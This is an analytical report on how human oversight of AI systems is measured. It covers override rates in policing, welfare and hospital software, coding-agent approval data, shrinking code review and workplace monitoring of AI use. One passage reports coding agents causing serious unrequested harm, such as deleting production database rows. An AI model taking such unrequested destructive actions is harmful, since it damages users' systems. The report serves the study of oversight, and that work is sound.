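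In many trials, the same person works with the tool on some cases or days and without it on others. This design can make a harmful tool look helpful. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they start using AI. After months of use, they still find them in 28% with the AI on, but in only 22% with it off. Comparing "on" days with "off" days would show a gain of 6 percentage points from the AI, even though patients examined on "on" days are no better off than before and those examined on "off" days are worse off. The Polish figures would fit this pattern if AI did cause the decline.

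In the Dane County trial, the same judge also decided cases with and without the score. She could have applied what she learned from the scores to cases without them, which would make the two groups of cases more alike and hide a benefit. An earlier analysis of the trial looked for such carry-over and found none, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect it. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported or standard screening. If the same radiologists read scans in both groups, their experience with AI could have affected the standard group's results too.

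Penda avoided most of this problem by assigning the tool to clinicians rather than to patients. Long exposure may also help people. Among Penda clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits in which the tool's first rating was red fell from 45% to 35% during the earlier study, while it stayed between 45% and 50% for the others. The clinicians with the tool had apparently learned to avoid some mistakes before any warning appeared. Nobody took the tool away afterwards, so the study does not show whether the improvement would have lasted without it.

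Wang and Baiocchi recommend a trial in which some people always have the tool, some never have it, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. For example, a bank with 40 loan officers could give ten of them an AI score all year and ten no score. It could introduce the score in stages to another ten and withdraw it in stages from the last ten. In June, the bank could compare officers who had just received the score with those who had used it since January to see whether the longer-term users relied on it differently.

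This design divides people into more groups than a simple trial does, so it needs more of them to estimate the overall benefit as precisely. With ten officers in each group, one unusually careful officer could noticeably change the result. The method also assumes that the tool stays the same throughout. If the provider updates the model in May, the bank can no longer tell whether its officers have changed how they check the score or are responding to a different tool.

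## How often people overrule AI in daily use

Trials are slow and expensive, but many organisations already have cheaper evidence. Their software records what the AI proposed and what the person decided, so a supervisor can look up the override rate, which is the share of AI outputs that people reject or change. These records cover real work, sometimes over many years, but they usually don't show whether the AI was right.

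### Good and bad review with the same override rate

People override an AI both when they catch its errors and when they wrongly reject its correct outputs. If e is the AI's error rate, h the reviewer's catch rate and f her false override rate, then

override rate = e·h + (1−e)·f.

The table compares two invented reviewers who each check 1,000 outputs from an AI that is wrong 5% of the time.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
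|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (h) | 60% | 14% |
| False override rate (f) | 2% | 4.4% |
| AI errors caught | 30 | 7 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 19 | about 42 |
| Override rate | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Errors after review | 39 | about 85 |

The second reviewer catches about the same small share of errors as the testers who approved a coding agent's dangerous commands. After her review, 85 errors remain, compared with 50 if the AI had worked alone. A supervisor who looked only at override rates would think the two reviewers were equally good.

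A supervisor who knows roughly how often the AI is wrong can learn more from a very low override rate than from a high one. Each error caught takes one override, so the share of errors that reviewers catch is at most the override rate divided by the AI's error rate. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers override 1% of its outputs, they catch at most 20% of its errors. When the override rate is high, the supervisor can't conclude that reviewers catch many errors, because all of the overrides could be mistakes.

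### Police officers and employment clerks

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will attack her again. It has run since 2007 in all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. According to Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an external audit done without access to the system's data, an officer at the time filled in a form with 35 risk indicators, and the software calculated one of five risk levels from the answers. Women at higher levels got more protection, such as regular patrols near their homes, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

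According to an often-quoted figure, officers kept the software's risk level in 95% of cases. Eticas took the figure from a 2014 publication, and AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) also traces it to a study from that year. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) cites Eticas and still presents the figure as current practice. The police have revised the risk form since 2014 and replaced the whole system, so the figure is not a reliable measure of what officers do today.

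Officers could raise the danger level the software assigned but not lower it, so the 5% of cases they changed were all ones where they thought the level was too low. If the software's level was too low in 10% of cases, officers corrected at most half of them. The records cannot show how often officers thought the level was too high, because the system did not let them lower it.

The rule has a sensible purpose, which is to stop officers from removing protection that the software recommends. But raising a level creates more work for the police, so officers may hesitate to do it when they are busy. Eticas cites a 2020 publication reporting that officers relied more on the automatic result when the pandemic increased their workload, though the auditors had no data of their own on this.

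The new system, VioGén-2, started in October 2024, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025). In another of the ministry's announcements, a police official said it has new risk indicators and recalibrated algorithms. The rules for using it, set out in the Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), took effect at the end of June 2025. They abolish the lowest risk level, "no apreciado" (no risk detected), partly because some women at that level later suffered serious attacks. The remaining levels are low, medium, high and extreme.

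Under the new rules, the officer makes the final decision and may disagree with the software, but can still only raise the level. Sanz Gallardo describes the reform as expanding the room for human oversight. That may be true of the interviews and the personal protection plans, but officers have gained no new power to change the result. The old 95% figure also cannot be used to predict how often officers will raise the level now, because a better-calibrated score should need fewer changes and officers can no longer raise cases from the lowest level, which has been abolished.

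The override rate was even lower in Poland's profiling of unemployed people. From 2014, software sorted them into three categories based on an interview, and the category determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category but did so in only about 0.6% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation. If the software put even 5% of people in the wrong category, clerks corrected at most about 12% of its mistakes.

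The clerks' low rate of overruling the software is a poor result unless the software was almost always right, which is hard to believe of a short questionnaire about someone's prospects of finding work. The foundation attributed the low rate partly to clerks' lack of time and fear of repercussions from their supervisors. Poland's government abandoned the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

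### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers tell which scores were wrong, which the Spanish and Polish records do not allow. Staff called screeners at the county's hotline for child abuse and neglect decide which calls to send for investigation. Since August 2016, software has given most calls a score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the software labels the call a "mandatory" investigation, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

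For some time, the software miscalculated some of its inputs, mostly because database queries wrongly returned zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those screeners had seen. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation.

The software labelled some calls as mandatory to investigate. Screeners sent 66% of these for investigation, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. They were less likely to follow the software when it was wrong, even though disagreeing required a supervisor's approval. The difference is modest. Some of the mislabelled calls may also have deserved investigation anyway, since screeners sent about 45% of all calls for investigation.

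Screeners did better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The later investigations suggest that they chose well. Caseworkers offered services to the family in more than half of the investigated calls whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated calls in that range. Nobody knows what investigations of the dismissed calls would have found.

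When the displayed score was too high, screeners' investigation rate was clearly lower only at the top of the scale. They may have been more willing to add an investigation than to drop one, which is understandable because a child could be injured if they wrongly dismiss a case.

A "wrong" score here means one that differs from what the software would have calculated with the right inputs. A correctly calculated score could still be a bad prediction, and the county's fix would not have removed that kind of error. The study does not show how often screeners caught it. Many of the miscalculations were also small.

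### Why the screeners may have done better

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the screeners resisted the faulty scores, but they discussed it with county staff and suggest several reasons. Screeners heard the call and had time to look up the family's history in the county's data system, which still held the correct information. They had also learned the job before the software arrived, so they knew how to judge a call without a score.

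The screeners therefore did not have to notice anything wrong with the software to correct its errors. Suppose the faulty query counted a father's criminal record as zero. A screener who reads the record and listens to the caller may send the case for investigation whatever the score is. She corrects the error because she uses information that the software failed to use.

A Spanish officer is in a weaker position to disagree with the software. She enters the answers from which VioGén calculates the risk, so if the victim is too afraid to mention a threat, the officer doesn't know about it and the calculation doesn't include it. She can still raise the risk level for a reason the form does not cover, and under the new rules officers should check their information with several sources, such as witnesses and relatives. But if she knows only what is on the form, she has little basis for disagreeing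 with the result.

De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners who start the job after the software arrives would do as well. The colonoscopy trials don't answer this, because they studied doctors who had already trained without AI. A county could find out by comparing how often new and experienced screeners follow scores that later turn out to be miscalculated.

The software showed screeners only a number, without an explanation or its inputs. Displaying the inputs might have helped someone notice the false zeros, but it might also have led screeners to trust the display, stop looking at the original records, and so miss more.

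The score changed screeners' decisions, though none of this proves that it was useful. Before they had the software, screeners investigated 58% of the calls that would have received the mandatory label, compared with 71% afterwards. They therefore took the software seriously without following it blindly, which is roughly what the county wanted.

### Doctors who dismiss most warnings

Doctors often override hospital software's warnings about a drug they are prescribing, such as an allergy, a high dose or a dangerous combination with another drug. Most of this software uses fixed rules and is much older than today's AI. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed the research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

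Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, studied about 157,000 alerts and found that clinicians overrode 53% of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about half of them appropriate. For example, a doctor may already know about a drug combination and have arranged blood tests to watch for problems, so she learns nothing new from the alert.

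A high override rate, like a low one, can hide differences in skill. Suppose two doctors each see 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are important, and each dismisses 900. The first reads the alerts and dismisses 880 unimportant ones and 20 important ones. The second dismisses nine out of ten without reading them, including 90 important ones. Both doctors have an override rate of 90%, but the second dismisses more than four times as many important alerts.

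False alarms can make a doctor more likely to dismiss later alerts. Each one takes a few seconds and leads her to expect that the next will probably be false too. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, found that each additional reminder in a visit made primary care clinicians 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Clinicians also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient.

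False alarms are not the only reason people dismiss warnings. At Penda's clinics in Nairobi, clinicians often failed to act fully on AI warnings that an expert panel considered safe and appropriate. But a hospital can reduce false alarms more easily than it can change its doctors' habits. If 900 of every 1,000 alerts are unimportant and the hospital removes 700 of those, one in three of the remaining alerts will matter, and doctors will have more than three times as long to read each one. The hospital would have to check that it was not removing important alerts.

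Setting a target for the override rate is a bad idea, whether the supervisor wants fewer overrides or more. If a hospital punished doctors for dismissing alerts, some would cancel suitable prescriptions. If a bank required its loan officers to override at least 5% of an AI's decisions, they might choose those cases at random.

### What users of coding agents approve

Users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve 97% of its requests to take single actions but reject 39% of the plans it proposes.

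A plan is easier to judge than a single command. The agent describes the work in words before doing much of it, and the user usually knows what she wants. If she asked for a small correction and the agent proposes to rebuild the whole page, she can spot the mismatch without reading any code. This fits Mitchell and colleagues' suggestion that people should review logical units of work rather than every step.

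Still, neither the 39% nor the 97% measures how often users catch the AI's mistakes. Some users reject a plan because it contains a mistake, while others have changed their minds or prefer a different approach that would work equally well.

The approval rate also leaves out every action the software took without asking permission. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a request. Many of these rules cover programs such as Python, which can run almost any code, so they allow nearly everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission requests. To measure how much its developers check, a company would have to count these unreviewed actions too.

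Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, and the user has allowed 800 of them in advance with a broad rule. The agent asks her to approve the other 200, and she rejects six, which is 3% of the requests but 0.6% of the actions. If she later deletes the rule, she will see hundreds more harmless requests, and the share she rejects could fall even though she is checking more of the agent's work.

Anthropic also compared how often harm occurred with human approval and with auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for it. A severity score of 7 meant serious damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a company's production database. Harm at this level that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions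 with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These percentages come only from sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged for review, in accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis, so they do not describe ordinary sessions. The comparison therefore depends on how many sessions of each kind the pipeline flagged, which Anthropic does not report.

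An invented example shows how much this could matter.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Flagged sessions with such harm | 63 | 72 |

In this example, auto mode has the lower rate among flagged sessions but causes more harm in total. The reverse is just as possible, and if the pipeline flagged both modes' sessions equally often, auto mode was safer. People also chose their own mode, so users who approved actions by hand may have been working on riskier systems. The result agrees with Anthropic's experiment on dangerous commands, which made a fairer comparison, but adds only a little to it.

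### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People can also supervise an agent by watching it work and stopping it when it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users move towards this approach with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

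More experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for less experienced users. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it. With experience, users seem to move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed.

Anthropic argues that users who stop approving each action have not given up oversight and may have better instincts for when to intervene. That is plausible, and the rise in interruptions is evidence that they haven't simply stopped paying attention. However, a user who approves each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting the turn. Once she stops approving actions, interrupting is her main way to object, so interruptions would rise even if she objected less often.

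In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%. In another 17%, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Interruptions are therefore often part of ordinary teamwork, and a supervisor can learn little from them about whether the user caught an error.

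The study compares users with different amounts of experience, and those who reach 750 sessions are probably unusual. People who distrust the agent may have stopped using it long before then, leaving a group that was always more willing to let it run. Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first session onwards to tell whether experience itself makes users more willing to do so.

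Fewer interventions can also be a good sign, because an equally attentive user has less reason to step in when an agent makes fewer mistakes. Between August and December 2025, average interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The agent provides some of the oversight itself by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions can help when the agent detects that a request is ambiguous, but they do not protect the user when it misunderstands the task and continues without asking.

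Human involvement was also lower where the work was harder to check. For agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. A Claude model classified the actions from limited information, which did not show whether a person reviewed the finished work. A company might reasonably let an agent write a large program without interruption and then examine the result, but this would appear as less oversight in these data.

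### Twice as much code and less human review

A coding agent's finished work usually reaches colleagues as a pull request, a proposed change to a program that someone can review before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of completed pull requests.

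The developers reached the target in the tenth month. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, AI had written about 90% of pull requests, according to the company's own labels. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly.

Human review changed much more.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
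|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. People reviewed more changes than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew roughly ninefold. Each month, the typical reviewer wrote about as many reviews with comments as before and gave about twice as many approvals without comments.

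Reverts did not increase, so the lost human review may have been unnecessary. The automated reviewers may have caught the errors that people used to catch, or the newer AI models may have made fewer errors. Some of the earlier human reviews were also silent approvals, and dropping those might have done no harm.

But developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem and decides that reversing it is the best solution. They often repair the fault with another change instead. He and colleagues looked for such repairs and found that code authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after an AI-written change. They treat the result as suggestive because they had no data on which files each change affected, so they could not link a fix to the fault it repaired.

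Growth in the number of pull requests also makes the revert share look better than it is. If developers make 1,000 pull requests in March and 1,250 in April, and in April they reverse 20 of the March ones, the reverts are 2% of March's pull requests but only 1.6% of April's. He and colleagues point out that reverts and quick fixes don't capture security holes, outages or code that becomes harder to maintain. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly but leave open whether it declined more slowly.

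The decline in review also came more from the company's overall workload and policies than from carelessness about AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. The AI-labelled pull requests received about 9% more human comments after the target was announced and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion.

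Evidence from open-source projects is mixed on whether people review AI-written code less often than other code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of very active people may account for it.

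*On Autopilot?* (2026) found much less review. Most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review, and two thirds of them came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. Projects approved these outsiders' AI-assisted changes faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members. For changes written without AI, the pattern was the reverse. The outsiders may have submitted smaller or safer changes. If not, projects gave less scrutiny to the contributors who were less likely to know the code.

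### Which records would reveal real review

The most useful thing to add to the records is whether each override was correct. This would quickly distinguish the two hypothetical reviewers who share an override rate of 4.9%. The first was right in 30 of her 49 overrides, and the second in only 7 of hers. A supervisor who checked 20 overrides by each would expect to find about 12 correct ones from the first reviewer and 3 from the second. At two minutes per case, this would take 80 minutes.

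A supervisor cannot work out the catch rate by checking overrides, because the errors a reviewer missed are among the outputs the reviewer accepted. The first reviewer accepted 20 errors in 951 outputs, and the second accepted 43. In a random sample of 200 accepted outputs from each reviewer, the supervisor would find about four errors from the first and nine from the second, too few to compare the reviewers reliably. To measure what reviewers miss, she could check a larger sample or plant known errors in the outputs.

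Some outcomes are never known. If a loan officer overrides the AI and refuses a loan, the bank will not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Allegheny County has the same problem with calls that its screeners dismiss, unless another report comes in later. A senior colleague could judge a random sample of cases again without seeing the first decision. Her opinion is a weaker standard than a real outcome, but it covers decisions whether or not their outcomes are known.

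Review time is informative mainly when it is very short. Someone who approves a ten-page report after four seconds has not read it, but someone who takes ten minutes may have read it closely or may have been doing something else. Supervisors should therefore use review time to identify reviews too short to have been adequate, and avoid rewarding people for slow ones.

Later corrections can expose errors that everyone missed. Besides reverts, these corrections include amended diagnoses, successful appeals against a refused benefit, and customer complaints. To learn from them, the organisation has to link each one to the original AI output and to the person who approved it. It should also record each correction under the month when the error occurred, which avoids the distortion in the revert figures. Even then, a low count may mean either that a department's reviewers are good or that its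 customers rarely complain.

He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. A company that did this could compare faults in reviewed and unreviewed code. If only the safest changes skipped review, the comparison would unfairly favor unreviewed code, so the company would also need to have people review a random sample of those changes.

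## Monitoring how staff use AI: usage logs, surveys and interviews

An override record is created when software presents an output and asks a person to decide, but much office work with AI doesn't include that step. For example, an employee might ask a chatbot to summarise a contract, change a few sentences and paste the result into an email. To find out whether she checked the summary, her employer can look at the chatbot's records or ask her. The records don't show anything she did outside the chatbot, and she may forget or hide some of what she did.

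### From a prompt to a supervisor's report

Usage monitoring means collecting and reviewing records of who uses AI tools, for what, and with what result. For example, a bank employee might give an AI assistant a customer's account statements and ask for a summary to put in a loan file. The software can record her name, the time, her prompt, the attached files and the summary. What she does next is harder to record. If she copies the summary into an ordinary document, the log ends with the AI's output. If the bank has built the assistant into its loan software, it can also store the version she saves and compare it with the AI's summary. Without the saved version, a supervisor may find a wrong figure in the log and never learn that the employee corrected it.

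The bank then has to decide who may read the records. Its security staff might need the full text of a prompt that contains account numbers, while the employee's supervisor might need only the AI's summary and the saved version. Nobody has time to read everything, so the bank chooses which events will prompt a closer look, such as an account number sent to an outside service or a customer's complaint.

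Triggers produce false alarms. Suppose staff send 50,000 prompts a month, 50 of which contain confidential data, and the software flags 90% of those 50 and 1% of the harmless prompts. It will flag 45 real leaks and about 500 harmless prompts, so about one flag in 12 is real. Reviewers may start dismissing flags without reading them, as doctors do with drug warnings.

An aggregate report combines many people's records and leaves out their names. Anthropic describes a research tool, Anthropic Insights, that works this way. A Claude model reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of questions about each one, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user. The tool then groups similar answers to the open-ended questions. An employer could use this method to find out how often staff question an answer, without managers reading anyone's chats. The model may misread some conversations,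 so a person should check a sample of its answers.

Averages can also hide a reviewer who needs help. If ten reviewers spend an average of three minutes per output, nine of them may be taking 200 seconds while the tenth takes five seconds. A supervisor needs individual records to find that reviewer, but aggregate figures are enough to show that a whole team has too little time.

### Leaks, volume and quality of review

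Employers monitor AI use for several purposes, and records that suit one of them may be useless for another.

| Purpose | Records needed | Possible trigger for a closer look | What the records miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing data leaks | Text and files that staff send to AI tools | A customer's account number in a prompt | Use on private phones and accounts |
| Measuring volume of use | Log-ins, prompts and computing costs | A sudden rise in one team's costs | Whether the work is correct |
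| Checking quality of review | The AI's output, the final version and a known right answer | An approved output that contained a planted error | Checks that people make outside the tool |

The number of prompts staff send is the easiest thing to measure and the least useful for oversight. If a bank's staff send 10,000 prompts a day, the bank knows that they use the tool, but not whether anyone reads the answers. How well staff check the answers is the hardest thing to measure, because the bank needs cases where it knows the correct answer.

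### What European law allows

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must also inform the affected workers and their representatives. These duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest. They do not cover an ordinary office chatbot or expressly require an employer to record how carefully people check outputs.

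Monitoring software can itself be high-risk, because Annex III of the Act lists AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. If a bank bought an AI system to score how carefully its loan officers review another AI's recommendations, it would probably have to assign a competent person to oversee those scores.

The GDPR applies to a much wider range of tools, because a log that names an employee is personal data. The employer needs a legal basis for collecting it, and consent is usually a weak one because employees can rarely refuse freely. Many employers rely on their legitimate interests, which they must weigh against the employee's. They must also define a purpose, collect no more than it requires and delete what they no longer need. A bank that collects prompts to prevent leaks therefore cannot simply use them later to rank its staff.

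National law can give workers' representatives more than a right to information. In Germany, an employer generally needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before introducing technology to monitor their behaviour or performance. German courts also apply this rule to technology that is merely capable of such monitoring, so it can cover an AI assistant whose logs identify users. The employer and the works council could agree, for example, to test reviewers with planted errors but report the results only by team.

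### Use that employers do not see

Logs from approved tools do not show what staff do with unapproved ones. If a bank blocks an outside chatbot and the number of recorded leaks falls by half, its staff may have become more careful, or they may be using the chatbot on their phones. Researchers mostly have to rely on surveys and interviews to learn about hidden use.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 47-country survey led by the University of Melbourne in collaboration with KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that also advises companies on AI. The survey began in November 2024 and covered more than 48,000 people, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. More than 32,000 of them were workers, of whom 58% said they intentionally used AI at work. Almost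 half admitted to using it inappropriately, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page.

Only 39% of respondents reported any training in AI, and 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*. The study also found that 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% made mistakes in their work because of AI, the Rwandan newspaper The New Times reports. The 66% is a share of people, so it does not measure the share of AI outputs that went unchecked.

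A newer survey, *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), covers a narrower group of 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who did most of their work on a computer. Glean, a company that sells a workplace AI platform, ran the survey with university researchers between December 2025 and January 2026. About a third of the respondents worked in IT, and the sample used AI more than the general workforce does.

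In this survey, 38% of respondents used AI tools that their employer had not approved, 37% used approved tools in ways that broke the rules, and half did at least one of the two. About a third (32%) hid their AI use from their organisation. Only 60% had read their employer's AI policy in full, so some of the others may have broken rules they did not know about and could not report.

People who benefit more from AI are more likely to hide that they use it. Among those who said that AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work, 36% hid their use, compared with 24% of those who reported the least benefit. One reason is that employees who finish early may be given more work, and another is fear of losing their jobs. In organisations without recent layoffs, 18% hid their AI use, compared with 36% where there had been layoffs and 64% where the employer had cited AI as a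 reason for them. These are correlations, and companies that cite AI in layoffs probably differ in other ways, but their staff have an obvious reason not to show how much of their work AI can do.

Hidden AI use weakens any oversight that depends on a supervisor knowing where AI was involved. For example, she cannot plant errors in the output of a tool she does not know about, and she may check a colleague's report less carefully because she thinks he wrote it himself.

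### Whether monitoring changes behaviour

Monitoring can defeat its purpose by changing how people behave. Some technology companies count tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, and treat high numbers as a sign of productive AI use. Until early 2026, Meta had an internal leaderboard on which employees competed by token use. An engineer at a major technology company told Hinds and colleagues, "I'm not ashamed to say I need to do tokenmaxxing," and described asking the AI questions that the company's documentation already answered and having it build features that nobody wanted.

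Measuring quality as well as productivity may slightly reduce careless AI use. Hinds and colleagues counted several kinds of careless or rule-breaking AI use by workers, such as delivering work they could not explain. Where the employer measured only productivity, 74% of workers admitted to at least one, compared with 64% where it measured both. Employers that measure quality may also give people more time, so the measurement may not explain the difference.

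Hinds and colleagues also argue that monitoring feels like surveillance when the data go only to managers, and that this leads workers to game the numbers and hide problems. In support, they report that organisations whose staff reported a transformative benefit from AI were more likely than the rest to track AI use (73% against 44%) and to let employees see their own data (71% against 40%). This suggests that tracking and good results can go together, but it does not test the argument about surveillance. That would require comparing how often people hide their use with and without access to their own data.

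Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi provide better evidence that monitoring can improve how staff behave. Clinicians there left fewer AI warnings unresolved after managers started tracking them, though the coaching and the faster software may have mattered more than the tracking.

An employer could test whether monitoring helps staff catch AI errors by randomly choosing 20 of 40 teams, telling them that it would examine how they reviewed AI outputs, and giving them feedback. It would then plant errors in the outputs that all 40 teams reviewed and compare how many each group caught. The employer would also need to survey both groups anonymously, because the logs would not show work that a team had moved to private accounts.

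### The hours spent checking

Hinds and colleagues call the work of making AI usable "botsitting" and estimate that it takes 6.4 hours of a worker's week. Checking for mistakes accounts for only part of that time, though news reports could give the impression that it accounts for all of it.

| Activity | Hours per week |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI information it lacks | 2.3 |
| Reviewing its outputs | 2.2 |
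| Finding and fixing the cause of a problem | 1.7 |
| Other work, such as cleaning up and switching tools | 0.2 |

Review in the ordinary sense therefore takes a little over two hours. Workers also said that AI automation saved them about 11 hours a week. Some may already have allowed for the extra work in that estimate, so we can't subtract 6.4 from 11 and conclude that the real saving is 4.6 hours. Both figures also depend on workers' memory of how they divided their time.

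In the survey, 69% of AI users admitted to "botshitting", which Hinds and colleagues define as delivering AI-generated work that one has not verified, does not fully understand or could not defend. That figure also includes people who used unapproved tools, so it would count an analyst who checks every number but uses her own chatbot account. The separate answers are more informative: 39% sometimes delivered AI-assisted work they had not fully checked, 41% sometimes delivered work they could not explain, and 12% knowingly used output they believed was wrong. In healthcare, the share who sometimes delivered work they had not fully checked was lower, at 32%.

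Managers were 6% more likely than other employees or executives to admit to at least one of these behaviours. Hinds and colleagues suggest that senior leaders press managers for speed while the managers' own teams send them unchecked work. The difference is small, but it is a reason to doubt that managers carefully check work again before approving it.

Among workers who said AI wore them out, 95% admitted to at least one form of this behaviour, compared with 55% of the rest. Fatigue may lead people to cut corners, or a heavy workload may cause both.

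Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on adopting AI, and researchers at the University of California, Riverside asked 1,488 full-time workers in the United States about fatigue. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of AI users said that using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools too much had at some point tired them mentally beyond what they could cope with.

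The question combines using AI with overseeing it, so the 14% does not show how many people were tired from checking. It also names AI as the cause, so respondents have to judge whether AI or the rest of their job exhausted them. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a more relevant comparison from the same survey. People whose AI work needed a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting text that a model had written, reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. They may also have had harder jobs, which could explain some of the difference.

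Fatigue matters for oversight only if it makes people miss errors. Some of BCG's respondents said they made more small mistakes, but nobody counted the mistakes. In Buser's study, airport screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress but detected threats just as well. Fatigue is a problem for employers in any case. In the BCG survey, 34% of workers with this fatigue intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of the others. According to Rogelberg, fatigue was less common where managers gave training and support.

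### How experienced developers oversee agents

Interviews can uncover forms of oversight that survey writers didn't think to ask about. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. Twelve used AI agents every day, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The developers described four kinds of oversight work.

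| Oversight work | What developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Set limits before giving the agent a task, such as a list of things it must never delete | Many felt they had little real control over the agent |
| Joint planning | Drafted a plan with the agent and split the task into small pieces | They could not tell how much detail the agent needed |
| Live monitoring | Looked at the agent's activity and stopped it if necessary | Correcting an agent midway often failed, so they had to start again |
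| Later review | Read the changes and ran tests | They had not written the code, and had to review it again after every fix |

Live monitoring was rare. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because the developers had divided their work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly. The developers put much more effort into planning, partly to reduce how much they would have to review later.

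Even so, the developers used shortcuts because reviewing all the code took too long. Some trusted the agent's plan or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, while others skimmed summaries and looked for anything odd. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the supplied tests caught none of the silent errors.

The riskiest shortcut was trusting the agent on subjects the developer did not know. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another gave two agents the same request and trusted the result more if they agreed. This is better than no check, but two AI systems can make the same mistake.

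Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to software that produces more than a person can read. That is convincing where developers check more carefully when more is at stake. One developer let agents "run wild" on demonstrations that nobody would depend on, while another read and approved every line of serious software. It is less convincing for the developer who trusts an agent because he cannot judge its work, since he cannot tell when the stakes call for more checking.

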